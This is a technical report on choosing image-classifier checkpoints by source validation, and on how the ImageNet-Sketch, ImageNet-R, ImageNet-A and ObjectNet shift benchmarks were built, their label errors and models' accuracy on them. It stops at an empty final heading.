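# Source Validation and Target Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet

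## Source data, target data and training checkpoints

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label, such as "lemon" or "goldfish", from a fixed list. Since the early 2010s, researchers have mostly trained and scored classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They report accuracy on ImageNet photographs that were not used in training. In practice, people also use classifiers on other pictures, such as drawings, paintings, or snapshots of household objects lying at odd angles. A distribution shift is a difference between the training data (the source) and the data the classifier is later used on (the target).

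Suppose a team trains a classifier on ImageNet and saves a copy of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) after every pass through the data. Each saved copy is a checkpoint. The team scores every checkpoint on held-out ImageNet photographs, then uses the highest-scoring one to classify sketches. Because sketches differ from photographs, that checkpoint may not be the most accurate one on sketches.

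This procedure is called source validation. It works if accuracy on held-out ImageNet images (source accuracy) and accuracy on the sketches (target accuracy) peak at the same checkpoint, but they may not. Suppose checkpoint 30 has the best source accuracy, 76%, and a target accuracy of 24%, while checkpoint 18 has a source accuracy of 75% and a target accuracy of 27%. The team deploys checkpoint 30, so its target accuracy is three points lower than it would be with checkpoint 18. This difference is called selection regret. The team can't detect it without labelled sketches. Researchers who have labelled target images can pick checkpoint 18 directly, which is called oracle selection. This is a useful comparison in research but isn't possible in a real deployment.

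### ImageNet-1k and its three splits

In this setting, "ImageNet" nearly always means ImageNet-1k, the classification data of a yearly contest that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers built it. They chose 1,000 classes, none containing another, from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns in a hierarchy. Some classes are very specific, including 120 breeds of dog. The organisers collected pictures by entering each class's synonyms into image search engines, along with translations into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, then voted on whether each picture contained the object.

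The version in use since 2012 has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Each class has between 732 and 1,300 training images. The validation set has 50 images per class, and one percentage point of accuracy on it corresponds to 500 images.

The usual measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the model's highest-ranked class matches the label. The ImageNet contest settled on a more lenient rule, top-5, which counts an answer as correct if the label is among the model's five highest-ranked classes. The leniency is reasonable because each image has only one label but may well show objects from several classes, and top-1 accuracy counts a prediction as wrong if it names one of the other objects.

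Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 of the test images by hand and found only five labelling errors. But *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) collected new labels for the validation images with a more careful procedure, and the gains of recent classifiers were substantially smaller on these than on the original labels. Both findings can hold because the original workers judged whether an object was present, not whether it was the best or only answer. A small lead in source accuracy between checkpoints may therefore partly reflect a better fit to the way ImageNet was labelled.

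### Why the validation set is usually the test set

In the textbook procedure, researchers fit the weights on a training set, use a validation set to make choices such as which checkpoint to keep, and measure the final score on a test set after all choices are made. ImageNet-1k has sets with these names, but researchers use them differently. The organisers never released the 2012 test labels, so teams had to submit predictions to a server that limited the number of attempts. Most publications therefore report accuracy on the 50,000 validation images, as Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) point out in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, and developers commonly tune their models on the same images.

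If a team picks its checkpoint on those images and also reports its score on them, the score is biased upward. Each measured accuracy includes some random error, and the highest of thirty measurements is more likely than the others to be too high. To avoid this bias, the team needs other images for source validation, and the obvious place to get them is the training set.

In *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning*, Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2023) set aside 10,240 training images, under 1% of the total and about ten per class on average, for model selection and early stopping. Early stopping means ending a run when validation accuracy no longer improves, or going back to the checkpoint where it was highest. They used the shifted test sets only for evaluation, which matters just as much because using target labels for tuning is oracle selection.

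ImageNet's training images came from several search engines, including Google, MSN, Yahoo and Flickr, while its validation images came almost entirely from Flickr. Recht and colleagues warn that the splits are therefore not random samples from a single collection. A model's accuracy on images split off from the training set may differ from its accuracy on the official 50,000 validation images, even if the model has seen neither, so checkpoints should be compared on the same set.

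### Epochs, pretraining and fine-tuning

A network trains on small batches of images, adjusting its weights slightly after each one. One full pass through the training set is an epoch. With the batches of 512 that Xiao and colleagues used, an epoch of ImageNet-1k takes about 2,480 adjustments, and their ten-epoch runs take about 24,800. Saving one checkpoint per epoch gives ten candidates from such a run and misses any peak in accuracy that falls between two saves.

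Many classifiers are first trained on a large and varied collection, which is called pretraining, and then trained further on a specific dataset, which is called fine-tuning. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the two common ways to fine-tune. End-to-end fine-tuning changes all the weights. A linear probe, which takes less computation, keeps the pretrained network fixed and trains only a linear classifier on top of it, a single layer that turns the network's internal description of an image into a score for each class. This changes how the class scores weigh the information the network extracts from an image, but not what it extracts.

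CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the most important pretrained model for this subject. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, two networks that each turn their input into a list of numbers. During training, CLIP was given an image and had to pick which of 32,768 randomly sampled text snippets had accompanied it on the internet. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the technical paper on CLIP, reports pretraining on 400 million image-text pairs for 32 epochs. CLIP therefore processed 12.8 billion images, counting repeats, which is about as many as in 10,000 epochs of ImageNet-1k. The number of epochs is therefore hard to interpret without the size of the dataset.

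After such training CLIP can classify images without any labelled examples of the classes, which makes it a zero-shot model. The procedure has three steps:

1. Write a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and run each caption through the text encoder.
2. Run the image through the image encoder.
3. Compare the image's numbers with each caption's numbers and choose the class with the closest match. In symbols, with g for the image encoder and h for the text encoder, the prediction for image x is the class j whose caption s_j gives the largest inner product of g(x) and h(s_j).

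Used this way, CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015, without training on any of the 1.28 million labelled images. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *CLIP*, reports that fitting a linear classifier to CLIP's features on ImageNet raised ImageNet accuracy by almost 10% but did not improve average accuracy across seven other datasets meant to test robustness. A team relying only on source validation would have seen the large improvement on ImageNet and missed the lack of improvement on the other datasets.

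The original papers use these terms differently. Wortsman and colleagues call the fine-tuning data the "target distribution" because fine-tuning aims at it. In this report, when someone fine-tunes CLIP on ImageNet, ImageNet is the source and the sketches or paintings are the target. Many other papers call source accuracy "in-distribution" (ID) accuracy and target accuracy "out-of-distribution" (OOD) accuracy. Wortsman and colleagues avoid the ID and OOD labels because they consider "in-distribution" imprecise for a zero-shot model, which has not trained on the ImageNet data.

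### Natural and synthetic shift

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) divides distribution shifts into synthetic and natural. A synthetic shift comes from modifying existing images to test robustness. Such modifications include added noise, blur, simulated fog or snow, heavy JPEG compression, and adversarial examples, in which an attacker computes tiny pixel changes that make the model fail. A natural shift uses only unmodified images and comes from differences in how people gathered them.

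The four test sets of most interest all count as "natural", a slightly odd word for a category that includes pictures of drawings. ImageNet-Sketch contains sketches of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 classes. ImageNet-A contains photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, also from 200 classes. ObjectNet shows objects from new viewpoints on new backgrounds, and 113 of its classes overlap with ImageNet's.

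Synthetic shifts take much less work to produce. Blurring the 50,000 validation images takes an afternoon, and the labels already exist. However, Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions and found that robustness to synthetic shifts such as blur and noise often carried over little or not at all to real changes of data. They compared models by effective robustness, which is the target accuracy a model has beyond what would be expected from its source accuracy. Their models predate CLIP, but the study is large enough to cast doubt on synthetic shifts as a substitute for the team with no labelled sketches.

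The mildest natural shift in regular use is ImageNetV2, a new test set that Recht and colleagues made by repeating ImageNet's collection procedure. They searched Flickr with the same kind of queries, mostly for photographs from the year after the 2012 data release, and gathered 208,145 candidates. At least ten Mechanical Turk workers judged each one. The researchers then drew ten images per class, 10,000 in all, so that worker acceptance rates were distributed roughly as they were for the original validation images. Models still lost 11 to 14 points, with the best falling from 82.9% to 72.2%. Their ranking hardly changed, and the better models lost slightly less, which is evidence against the suspicion that years of tuning on the validation set had produced gains that don't carry over to new images. Much of the drop may come from the voting. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying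 Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, point out that with so few votes per image some poor candidates get high acceptance rates by chance, and that the raw Flickr pool held more poor candidates than the filtered ImageNet. Matching on noisy votes therefore let in harder images. With 40 workers per image, the average acceptance rate was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNetV2, and after correction about 3.6 of the original 11.7 points of average loss remained unexplained.

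A gain on ImageNetV2 is weak evidence of a gain under larger shifts. Xiao and colleagues scored a CLIP model before and after standard end-to-end fine-tuning on ImageNet, averaging over three runs. Accuracy rose from 63.4% to 75.9% on ImageNet and from 55.9% to 64.7% on ImageNetV2. It fell on the other four sets, from 69.3% to 57.0% on ImageNet-R, from 31.4% to 20.0% on ImageNet-A, from 44.5% to 39.5% on ObjectNet and from 42.3% to 39.8% on ImageNet-Sketch. Selecting by source validation would therefore pick the fine-tuned model, and a check on ImageNetV2 would support that choice. If the original CLIP model counts as checkpoint zero, the selection regret on ImageNet-R would be at least 12.3 points, and more if an intermediate checkpoint scored higher than the original.

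### Target accuracy and OOD detection

The abbreviation OOD also appears in "OOD detection", which is a different task. Target accuracy measures how often the model gives shifted images the right label. Every shifted image has a right label, since a charcoal sketch of a goldfish still belongs to the goldfish class. In OOD detection, the system should recognize images that belong to none of its classes and reject them. A typical detector computes a score from the classifier's outputs or internal activity and rejects every image whose score falls below a threshold.

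A model can do well at one task and badly at the other, so target accuracy can't be inferred from results about detection. Source accuracy is also a poor guide to detection. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 56 ResNet-50 models that differed only in how they were trained on ImageNet, using 21 detection methods and eight sets of images from unknown classes. Up to the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50, about 76%, more accurate models tended to be better at detection (a rank correlation of 0.38, where 1 would be perfect agreement). Above that level, the correlation was very slightly negative, at −0.08. Some of the training methods that raise ImageNet accuracy the most, such as blending pairs of training images, also make known and unknown images harder to tell apart.

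## How ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R were built

ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R keep ImageNet's classes but depict the objects differently, for example as drawings, paintings or toys. People recognize most of these easily, so a large drop in a classifier's accuracy suggests that it relies on something in photographs that drawings lack. The leading candidate is texture, meaning small local patterns such as scales, fur or wood grain.

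### ImageNet-Sketch

*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch to test a training method. Its opening example is a tortoise and a sea turtle, which can be told apart by the shape of the shell and feet. But people mostly photograph sea turtles in the sea and tortoises on land, so a classifier can do well on photographs by looking at patches of water. The researchers worried that any cue that fits inside a small patch, such as colour or texture, may stop working on pictures from other sources.

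Their method, patch-wise adversarial regularization (PAR), penalizes reliance on such cues. An early layer of a convolutional network represents each small patch of an image separately. PAR adds a small classifier that predicts the object's class from one patch at a time. The small classifier trains to improve these predictions, while the main network trains to classify the whole image correctly and to make the small classifier fail. The main network minimizes L_image − λ × L_patch, where L_image is its own loss (a measure of error), L_patch is the small classifier's average loss over all patches, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To do both, the main network has to combine information from different parts of the image. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty can lower accuracy on the original data, where local patterns do predict the class. Source validation would then count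 against PAR even if PAR improved accuracy on drawings.

Wang et al. needed drawings of ImageNet's classes to test PAR at full scale, but the existing sketch collections they knew of had only 7, 125 and 345 classes. They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each class's standard name, with the colour filter set to black and white, and took 100 results per class. They then deleted irrelevant pictures and pictures of similar but different classes by hand. They wanted 50 images for each of the 1,000 classes, to match the validation set. If a class had fewer than 50 left, they added flipped and rotated copies to reach that number, so the score for such a class depends on fewer than 50 original drawings.

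The paper and the authors' repository, *ImageNet Sketch*, both give a total of 50,000 images. The copies in circulation are slightly larger. TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists 50,889 images, though it also describes 50 per class, and *MoETTA* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the same total. None of these sources explains the extra 889. The surplus probably dates from the original release, because Wang and colleagues' own results don't fit a total of 50,000. They report that AlexNet, an older network, classified 6,123 sketches correctly, with an accuracy of 12.04%. That count would be 12.25% of 50,000 images, but it is 12.04% of about 50,850. Some classes must therefore have more than 50 images. The surplus is too small to affect scores much, and papers that quote different totals have probably used the same files.

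AlexNet, the baseline, had a top-1 accuracy of 12.04%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing, and a top-5 accuracy of 24.80%. Five more epochs on ImageNet with PAR raised top-1 accuracy to 13.06%, and the best variant, which also trained on altered copies of the photographs, reached 15.01%. Some errors fit the idea that AlexNet relies on patches. It classified a stethoscope as a hook, a tricycle as a safety pin and an Afghan hound as a mop, and PAR classified all three correctly. PAR also made new errors, such as classifying three keyboards, two of them with missing keys, as crossword puzzles. Overall, it corrected 1,617 of AlexNet's errors but misclassified 1,098 images that AlexNet had classified correctly. The small net gain means either that PAR removed little of the network's reliance on local patterns or that this reliance explains only part of the drop, and the experiment doesn't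 show which.

### ImageNet-R

In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) collected a wider range of depictions for ImageNet-R (short for ImageNet-Renditions). ImageNet's annotators had instructions to accept "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc.", and ImageNet-R has 30,000 images of the kinds those instructions excluded, from 200 ImageNet classes. The researchers searched mainly on Flickr, combining a class name with a kind of rendition, as in "lighthouse cartoon". The kinds included art, graffiti, embroidery, origami, paintings, sculptures, line drawings, tattoos, toys, plush objects and video games.

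Mechanical Turk workers then used a modified version of the ImageNetV2 interface to select the images that showed a rendition of the named object. Graduate students checked the selected images by hand to make sure that each had the correct label and didn't show objects from several classes.

The researchers had several reasons for using only 200 classes:

- Some classes, such as "triceratops", already consist largely of renditions in ImageNet, so they would not test a shift.
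- Renditions of some objects are hard to find. Strawberries were easier than radiators.
- Some classes are too similar. Annotators would struggle to tell a drawing of a Norwich terrier from one of a Norfolk terrier.
- With clearly different classes, a model's mistakes are egregious and the labels contain less noise.

ImageNet-R also includes drawings from ImageNet-Sketch. ImageNet-Sketch has roughly 10,000 drawings for any 200 classes, so up to a third of ImageNet-R may come from it. A model that handles line drawings badly will lose accuracy on both sets, so the two drops are not independent evidence.

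A standard ResNet-50 had an error rate of 63.9% on ImageNet-R, compared with 7.9% on photographs of the same 200 classes. Hendrycks and colleagues then tried various changes to the model and its training. The results appear below as accuracies, with the gap in percentage points.

| Model | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.1% | 36.1% | 56.0 |
| + pretraining on ImageNet-21K, a larger labelled set | 93.0% | 37.2% | 55.8 |
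| + self-attention layers | 93.0% | 36.8% | 56.2 |
| + speckle noise | 91.9% | 37.9% | 54.0 |
| + style transfer | 91.1% | 41.5% | 49.6 |
| + AugMix | 92.9% | 41.1% | 51.8 |
| + DeepAugment | 92.5% | 42.2% | 50.3 |
| + DeepAugment and AugMix | 92.0% | 46.8% | 45.2 |
| + adversarial training | 74.9% | 31.4% | 43.5 |
| ResNet-152, a larger network | 93.2% | 41.3% | 51.9 |

A team choosing among the ResNet-50 variants by source accuracy would take one of the two at 93.0%. That model's target accuracy would be about ten points lower than that of the model trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix, whose source accuracy is only one point lower. This is the same kind of loss as selection regret, but between training methods rather than checkpoints. The adversarially trained model has the smallest gap and the lowest target accuracy, so a small gap isn't a good result by itself.

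Style transfer, AugMix and DeepAugment all alter the training photographs in ways that often distort texture. Style transfer repaints them in the style of artworks, AugMix blends simple random edits, and DeepAugment passes them through image-processing networks with random disturbances inside. Hendrycks and colleagues take the gains on ImageNet-R as support for the texture-bias hypothesis, which holds that convolutional networks depend too much on texture. Their results on another test set strengthen the case by showing that the augmentations do not help with every kind of shift. A ResNet-50 trained on photographs of North American shopfronts had an error rate of 27.2% on similar photographs and 56.7% on French ones, and with the augmentations the error rate on the French photographs was still 55.4% to 59.3%. On ImageNet-R, even the best combination closed only about a fifth of the 56-point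 gap. The rest may come from texture reliance that the augmentations failed to remove, or from other causes.

### Wrong labels, duplicates and mixed content

When Hendrycks and colleagues reused the drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, they left out horizontally mirrored duplicates, completely black images and the whole "pirate ship" class, which contained the wrong images. They don't say how many images they left out, and these images presumably still affect scores on ImageNet-Sketch as released.

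The best estimate of wrong labels comes from *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), which relabelled ImageNet's validation set with trained annotators and used the new labels to calibrate a check on other test sets. The check uses two models whose errors are largely unrelated, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and the image-text model SigLIP2-g. When both gave the same answer for an ImageNet photograph, that answer was wrong 4.74% of the time. On ImageNet-Sketch, the models agreed on 33,120 images, and their answer differed from the official label for 13.38% of them. The excess over the ImageNet rate, 8.64 points, corresponds to 2,861 mislabelled images, or 5.6% of the set. The same calculation for ImageNet-R gives 456 images, or 1.5%.

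Volkov and colleagues call these figures lower bounds because they leave out wrong labels on images where the models disagree. But this assumes that the models share a wrong answer no more often on drawings than on photographs. Two models could easily pick the same wrong breed for a drawing of a dog because the drawing lacks colour, and the method would count that as a labelling error. The figure for ImageNet-Sketch could therefore be too high. The finding that its labels are less accurate than ImageNet-R's is more believable, because ImageNet-R went through a second round of filtering and has more distinct classes.

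Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, found a much higher rate of label errors among difficult sketches. The paper audited ImageNet-Hard, a collection of images that a CLIP model misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops. One annotator, who saw no model outputs, judged 34% of the sketches mislabelled, excluding those whose labels couldn't be decided. This isn't an estimate for ImageNet-Sketch as a whole, because selecting images that models get wrong also selects wrong labels. In ImageNet's validation set, Guo found that 11.1% of all labels were wrong, compared with 61% among the images that 66 classifiers all misclassified. Label errors may therefore make up a larger share of the measured errors of stronger models.

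There is less evidence about images that show several classes. The graduate students tried to remove them from ImageNet-R, but Wang and colleagues describe no such check for ImageNet-Sketch. Volkov and colleagues found that 33.3% of images in ImageNet's validation set contain objects from more than one class. If drawings more often show a single object, these images lower source accuracy more than target accuracy and make the gap look slightly smaller.

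*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) describes hand-labelling 1,000 images from each of several ImageNet test sets as natural, rendition or ambiguous. Almost all the sets that researchers usually treat as containing only one kind of image contained some of another. Stray photographs in a set of drawings would make a model trained on photographs look more robust than it is.

### Scores of recent models

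CLIP remains a common reference point. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, report that zero-shot CLIP with a ViT-B/16 image encoder scores 66.7% on ImageNet, 74.0% on ImageNet-R and 46.1% on ImageNet-Sketch. Accuracy can be higher on ImageNet-R than on ImageNet because ImageNet-R has fewer and more distinct classes, so measuring the gap fairly requires ImageNet accuracy on the same 200 classes.

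Huang and colleagues also compared more than 20 methods that adjust CLIP's predictions during testing, using the test images but not their labels. One method achieved the best accuracy on ImageNet-R, 79.3%, and another achieved the best on ImageNet-Sketch, 52.1%. A method that improves accuracy on one dataset can lower it on the other, even though both contain artistic depictions. A third method, BCA, raised accuracy on ImageNet-R by 1.3 points but cut it on ImageNet-Sketch from 46.1% to 35.8%.

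Volkov and colleagues' agreement counts give a minimum accuracy for two newer models. GPT-5.4 and SigLIP2-g agreed on the official label for about 72% of ImageNet-R and 56% of ImageNet-Sketch. Each model's accuracy is at least this high, and probably higher, because each will also be right on some images where they disagree. The ImageNet-R figure is far above the original ResNet-50's 36.1%, but neither figure cleanly measures robustness to a new kind of picture, because web pretraining data already contains sketches and art.

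Volkov and colleagues also marked renditions within ImageNet itself. They found 410 among the 31,448 validation images that show a single class, although the original workers had been told to accept only photographs. EfficientNetV2, a network trained on labelled images, scored 79.0% on these renditions, against 88.8% on all single-class images. The stronger EVA-02 fell from 91.5% to 87.3%, and GPT-5.4 fell from 77.9% to 75.6%, a difference that could be chance with only 410 images. All these drops are much smaller than ResNet-50's 56 points on ImageNet-R. Better models explain some of the difference, but the images probably do too, because these renditions came up in ordinary searches for a class and passed the original workers' check, so many may look fairly close to photographs.

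### What can explain a drop

Every image in ImageNet-Sketch is black and white, so the loss of colour could explain part of the drop in accuracy there. It explains less of a drop on ImageNet-R, which has many colourful paintings and toys alongside its line drawings. Wang and colleagues tested the effect of colour alone on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A ResNet-50 with about 92% accuracy scored 87.7% on greyscale versions of the images and 62.8% on colour negatives, drops of about 4 and 29 points. Colour may matter more among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, where it can separate similar species, but the test gives little reason to attribute most of a large drop to greyscale alone. It also suggests that the unnatural colours of some cartoons and graffiti could reduce accuracy more than a lack of colour.

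Texture changes in both sets. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) describes ImageNet-Sketch as "void of color and texture", which is slightly overstated, because hatching and pencil shading are textures too, though not those of fur or scales. The strongest evidence that texture matters is the effect of the augmentations on ImageNet-R. PAR's results on PACS, a small benchmark of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, give some support as well. PAR raised AlexNet's accuracy on sketches from 54.0% to 62.6% after training on the other three kinds of image, and its gains on those kinds were four points or less. But PAR penalizes colour and texture together, and sketches lack both the colours and the natural textures of photographs, so this result doesn't show which matters more.

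Drawings also sometimes omit the details that distinguish two classes. ImageNet-Sketch covers all 1,000 classes, including the 120 dog breeds, and some of its drawings may not show enough detail for anyone to name the breed. Part of the drop in accuracy would then come from drawings that nobody could classify, rather than from a flaw in the model. Testing people on the same drawings would show how large that part is. Hendrycks and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by dropping classes that are hard to tell apart, so a mistake on ImageNet-R is more clearly the model's fault. However, ImageNet-R mixes realistic sculptures with highly simplified origami, and a single average doesn't show which of these the model gets wrong.

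A sketch often shows one object on blank paper, such as a turtle without the sea behind it. A model that relies on backgrounds will lose accuracy on such a drawing even if it doesn't depend on texture. Volkov and colleagues' experiments with photographs suggest that this effect could be large. When they cropped each ImageNet photograph to its largest labelled object, the accuracy of four supervised models fell by 9 to 11 points. Some of that loss occurred because the full image may have several acceptable answers and the crop usually has fewer. ImageNet-R varies more in framing, since a photograph of a sculpture or toy often includes its surroundings, while a tattoo appears on skin.

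Class frequencies can explain very little of a drop in accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch, because it has close to 50 images per class, like the validation set. For ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues describe no fixed number per class. The average is 150, and classes that artists often depict may have more. If a model does better on the most common classes, its overall score will be higher than its average over classes. Averaging the accuracy of the 200 classes with equal weight, on both the source and target images, removes this effect. It doesn't change which classes are in the set, so a good score is still weak evidence that the model recognizes drawings of classes left out, such as radiators.

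## How ImageNet-A and ObjectNet were built

ImageNet-A and ObjectNet consist of ordinary photographs, so a drop in accuracy on them can't come from missing colour or drawing style. They differ from ImageNet in how the photographs were collected. For ImageNet-A, researchers kept only photographs that a particular kind of model had misclassified. For ObjectNet, other researchers paid people to photograph household objects at home, with the objects in randomly chosen poses.

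### Filtering photographs for ImageNet-A

ImageNet photographs tend to be simple, clear close-ups. Some contain cues that let a model name the object without recognizing it, such as the green pasture behind a cow. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) tried to build a test set without such easy images. They collected a large pool of photographs and removed those that a ResNet-50 classified correctly, a method known as adversarial filtration.

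The researchers picked 200 ImageNet classes that differ enough for any confusion between them to be egregious. They avoided classes whose appearance has changed since 2012 ("iPod"), vague classes ("spiral"), classes that often serve as a backdrop ("valley") and classes that tend to overlap ("honeycomb" and "bee house"). They then worked in four steps:

1. They downloaded photographs from sites including iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo, relying on the labels and tags that users had added. ImageNet's own test images were too few, since some classes would have had none left after filtering.
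2. They ran two ResNet-50s on ten crops of each photograph. Both had trained on ImageNet, and one had then been fine-tuned on the 200 classes. The researchers deleted a photograph if either network got any crop right, or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence.
3. They limited each confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, to 15 photographs, because a few confusions would otherwise have dominated the set.
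4. Graduate students, who had memorized the classes, selected clear photographs that showed only one of them.

For dragonflies, the researchers downloaded 81,413 photographs. Filtering with the ResNet-50s reduced these to 8,925, and limiting repeated confusions reduced them to 1,452. The students chose 80 of those, about one in a thousand of the original downloads. ImageNet-A has 7,500 images in total, so one percentage point of accuracy corresponds to 75 images.

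The students' checking matters more here than in an ordinary test set. If a user tags a photograph wrongly, a model that names the object correctly will disagree with the tag, so the filter will keep the photograph and only the students' check can remove it. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that the students classify about 90% of ImageNet-A correctly. The other 10% presumably includes difficult photographs and some wrong labels, so a model's score near 90% would be hard to interpret.

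Ordinary classifiers reach at least 90% on ImageNet photographs of the 200 classes. On ImageNet-A, a newly trained ResNet-50 reached 2.17%, and two other standard networks, VGG-19 and DenseNet-121, reached 2.11% and 2.16%. Changing the training images helped little. Style transfer, which had raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-R by more than five points, added 0.13 points on ImageNet-A. The best of these changes, CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another, raised accuracy to 7.3%. Pretraining on the larger ImageNet-21K gave 11.4%. Better architectures helped more. Res2Net-152, a modified convolutional network, scored 22.4%, and DeiT-base, a vision transformer, which doesn't use convolutions, scored 28.2%.

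After looking through tens of thousands of candidate images, the researchers described some recurring mistakes. Classifiers seemed to associate snow with shovels, wood with nails and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. One classifier labeled different frames of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel. These examples make reliance on backgrounds plausible, but nobody measured how much of ImageNet-A it explains. When the researchers fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on 80% of ImageNet-A, it still scored below 2% on the other 20%. It had learned no simple rule that would fix the errors, which is some evidence against a single shared cause.

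### The knee at ResNet-50's accuracy

On most natural shifts, target accuracy rises steadily with source accuracy, but Taori and colleagues found a bend, or "knee", in this relationship for ImageNet-A. Models with lower source accuracy than a ResNet-50 score close to chance on ImageNet-A, which is 0.5% for 200 classes. Above ResNet-50's source accuracy, each additional percentage point comes with at least eight points on ImageNet-A.

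Much of this steepness follows from simple arithmetic. Suppose a ResNet-50 misclassifies 10% of ordinary photographs in these classes. A model that gains one point on those photographs without making new errors corrects a tenth of the ResNet-50's errors, so it would gain ten points on a test set made up entirely of those errors. The real filter was stricter because it also removed images the ResNet-50 nearly classified correctly, but the example gives about the right slope.

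The filter also favours models that differ from ResNet-50, whether or not they are better. The accuracy of another model B on the filtered photographs is

P(B right | ResNet-50 wrong) = 1 − P(both wrong) / P(ResNet-50 wrong).

If ResNet-50 and model B each misclassify 1,000 photographs in a pool of 10,000, filtering with ResNet-50 keeps only the 1,000 that ResNet-50 gets wrong. B scores 0% on this filtered set if it fails on the same photographs, but about 90% if its errors are unrelated to ResNet-50's, because only about 100 of them fall in the set. In both cases, B is no more accurate than ResNet-50 on the full pool. The test excludes photographs that B gets wrong and ResNet-50 gets right. When the errors are unrelated, filtering with B instead would reverse the ranking.

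How much this matters depends on how far models' errors overlap. The errors of convolutional networks of the time overlapped heavily, so ImageNet-A is difficult for that whole generation. VGG-19 and DenseNet-121 did no better than the retrained ResNet-50. A ResNet-50 first trained on photographs of scenes, which might be expected to make different errors, scored only 1.56%.

Other networks show a larger effect. In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer, ViT-B/32, which both had a source accuracy of 75.75%. On ImageNet-A, the ResNet-50 scored 0.21% and the transformer 9.64%. On ObjectNet, whose makers did not select images that a model got wrong, the ResNet-50 did better, scoring 36.18% to the transformer's 30.89%. ImageNet-A's filter therefore probably explains at least part of the transformer's lead there. It may not explain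 all of it, because the transformer also led by four to six points on ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R.

Taori and colleagues point to a similar case in language processing. Swag, a test of commonsense reasoning, was also filtered to remove questions that existing models could answer. The best model at publication scored 59%, against 85% for a human expert. Two months later, a new model, BERT, scored 86%. A very low score on a filtered test may therefore be a poor guide to how long the test will stay difficult.

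The flat part of the curve is the bigger problem for choosing checkpoints, because every checkpoint of an ordinary ResNet-50 run is likely to fall on it. A score of 2.17% means about 163 correct images out of 7,500, and small differences between such scores don't reliably show when target accuracy peaks. ImageNet-A is more useful for models well above the knee of the curve, or for pretrained models such as CLIP that make different errors.

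### Staging photographs for ObjectNet

Photographs shared online mostly show objects in typical places and from typical angles. A chair usually stands upright on a floor, for example, and a classifier can exploit this. To counter this, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) used randomization, a standard control in experimental science, to choose the background, rotation and viewpoint of each object in *ObjectNet*.

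ObjectNet began with a list of 420 household objects. Removing 55 that were hard to move, unsafe, private or confusing to workers, and another 52 that were too rare, left 313 classes, of which 113 overlap with ImageNet. All are indoor objects that one person can handle, so ObjectNet has no live animals, cars or buildings. It therefore covers fewer kinds of things than ImageNet-A, but it shows them in more varied positions.

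Mechanical Turk workers took ObjectNet's photographs in their own homes. A phone app offered each worker ten objects, and the worker chose one they had available. The app described the object in a few words, without a picture, because an example might have steered workers towards a particular kind of chair or teapot. It then assigned one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom) and one of three viewpoints (from above, from the side or at 45 degrees). An animated box with labelled faces turned to one of 50 rotations, and its outline stayed on the camera screen while the worker lined up the object. Workers could match the rotation to within about 20 degrees. The app offered rare objects more often to keep the class sizes similar.

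5,982 workers submitted 95,824 photographs. The researchers checked every one and kept 50,000, the same number as in ImageNet's validation set. In 23% of the submissions, a worker who didn't have the object photographed a picture of it on a screen. Sites where many workers shared the same rooms produced 20% of the submissions, and about 10% had the wrong background, a visible face or other private information. Some photographs had more than one of these problems. The researchers removed only clear violations, so that the set would not favour objects that people find easy to recognize.

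ObjectNet has no training set, and its terms forbid updating any model's parameters on its images for any reason. Read literally, the terms rule out both fine-tuning and methods that adjust a model's weights on unlabelled test images. They don't rule out oracle selection, because picking the checkpoint with the best ObjectNet score changes no weights, but doing so would defeat the purpose of a separate test. Each image also has a one-pixel red border, which users must remove before testing. The border helps researchers detect ObjectNet images that have ended up in other datasets.

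### The drop of 40 to 45 points

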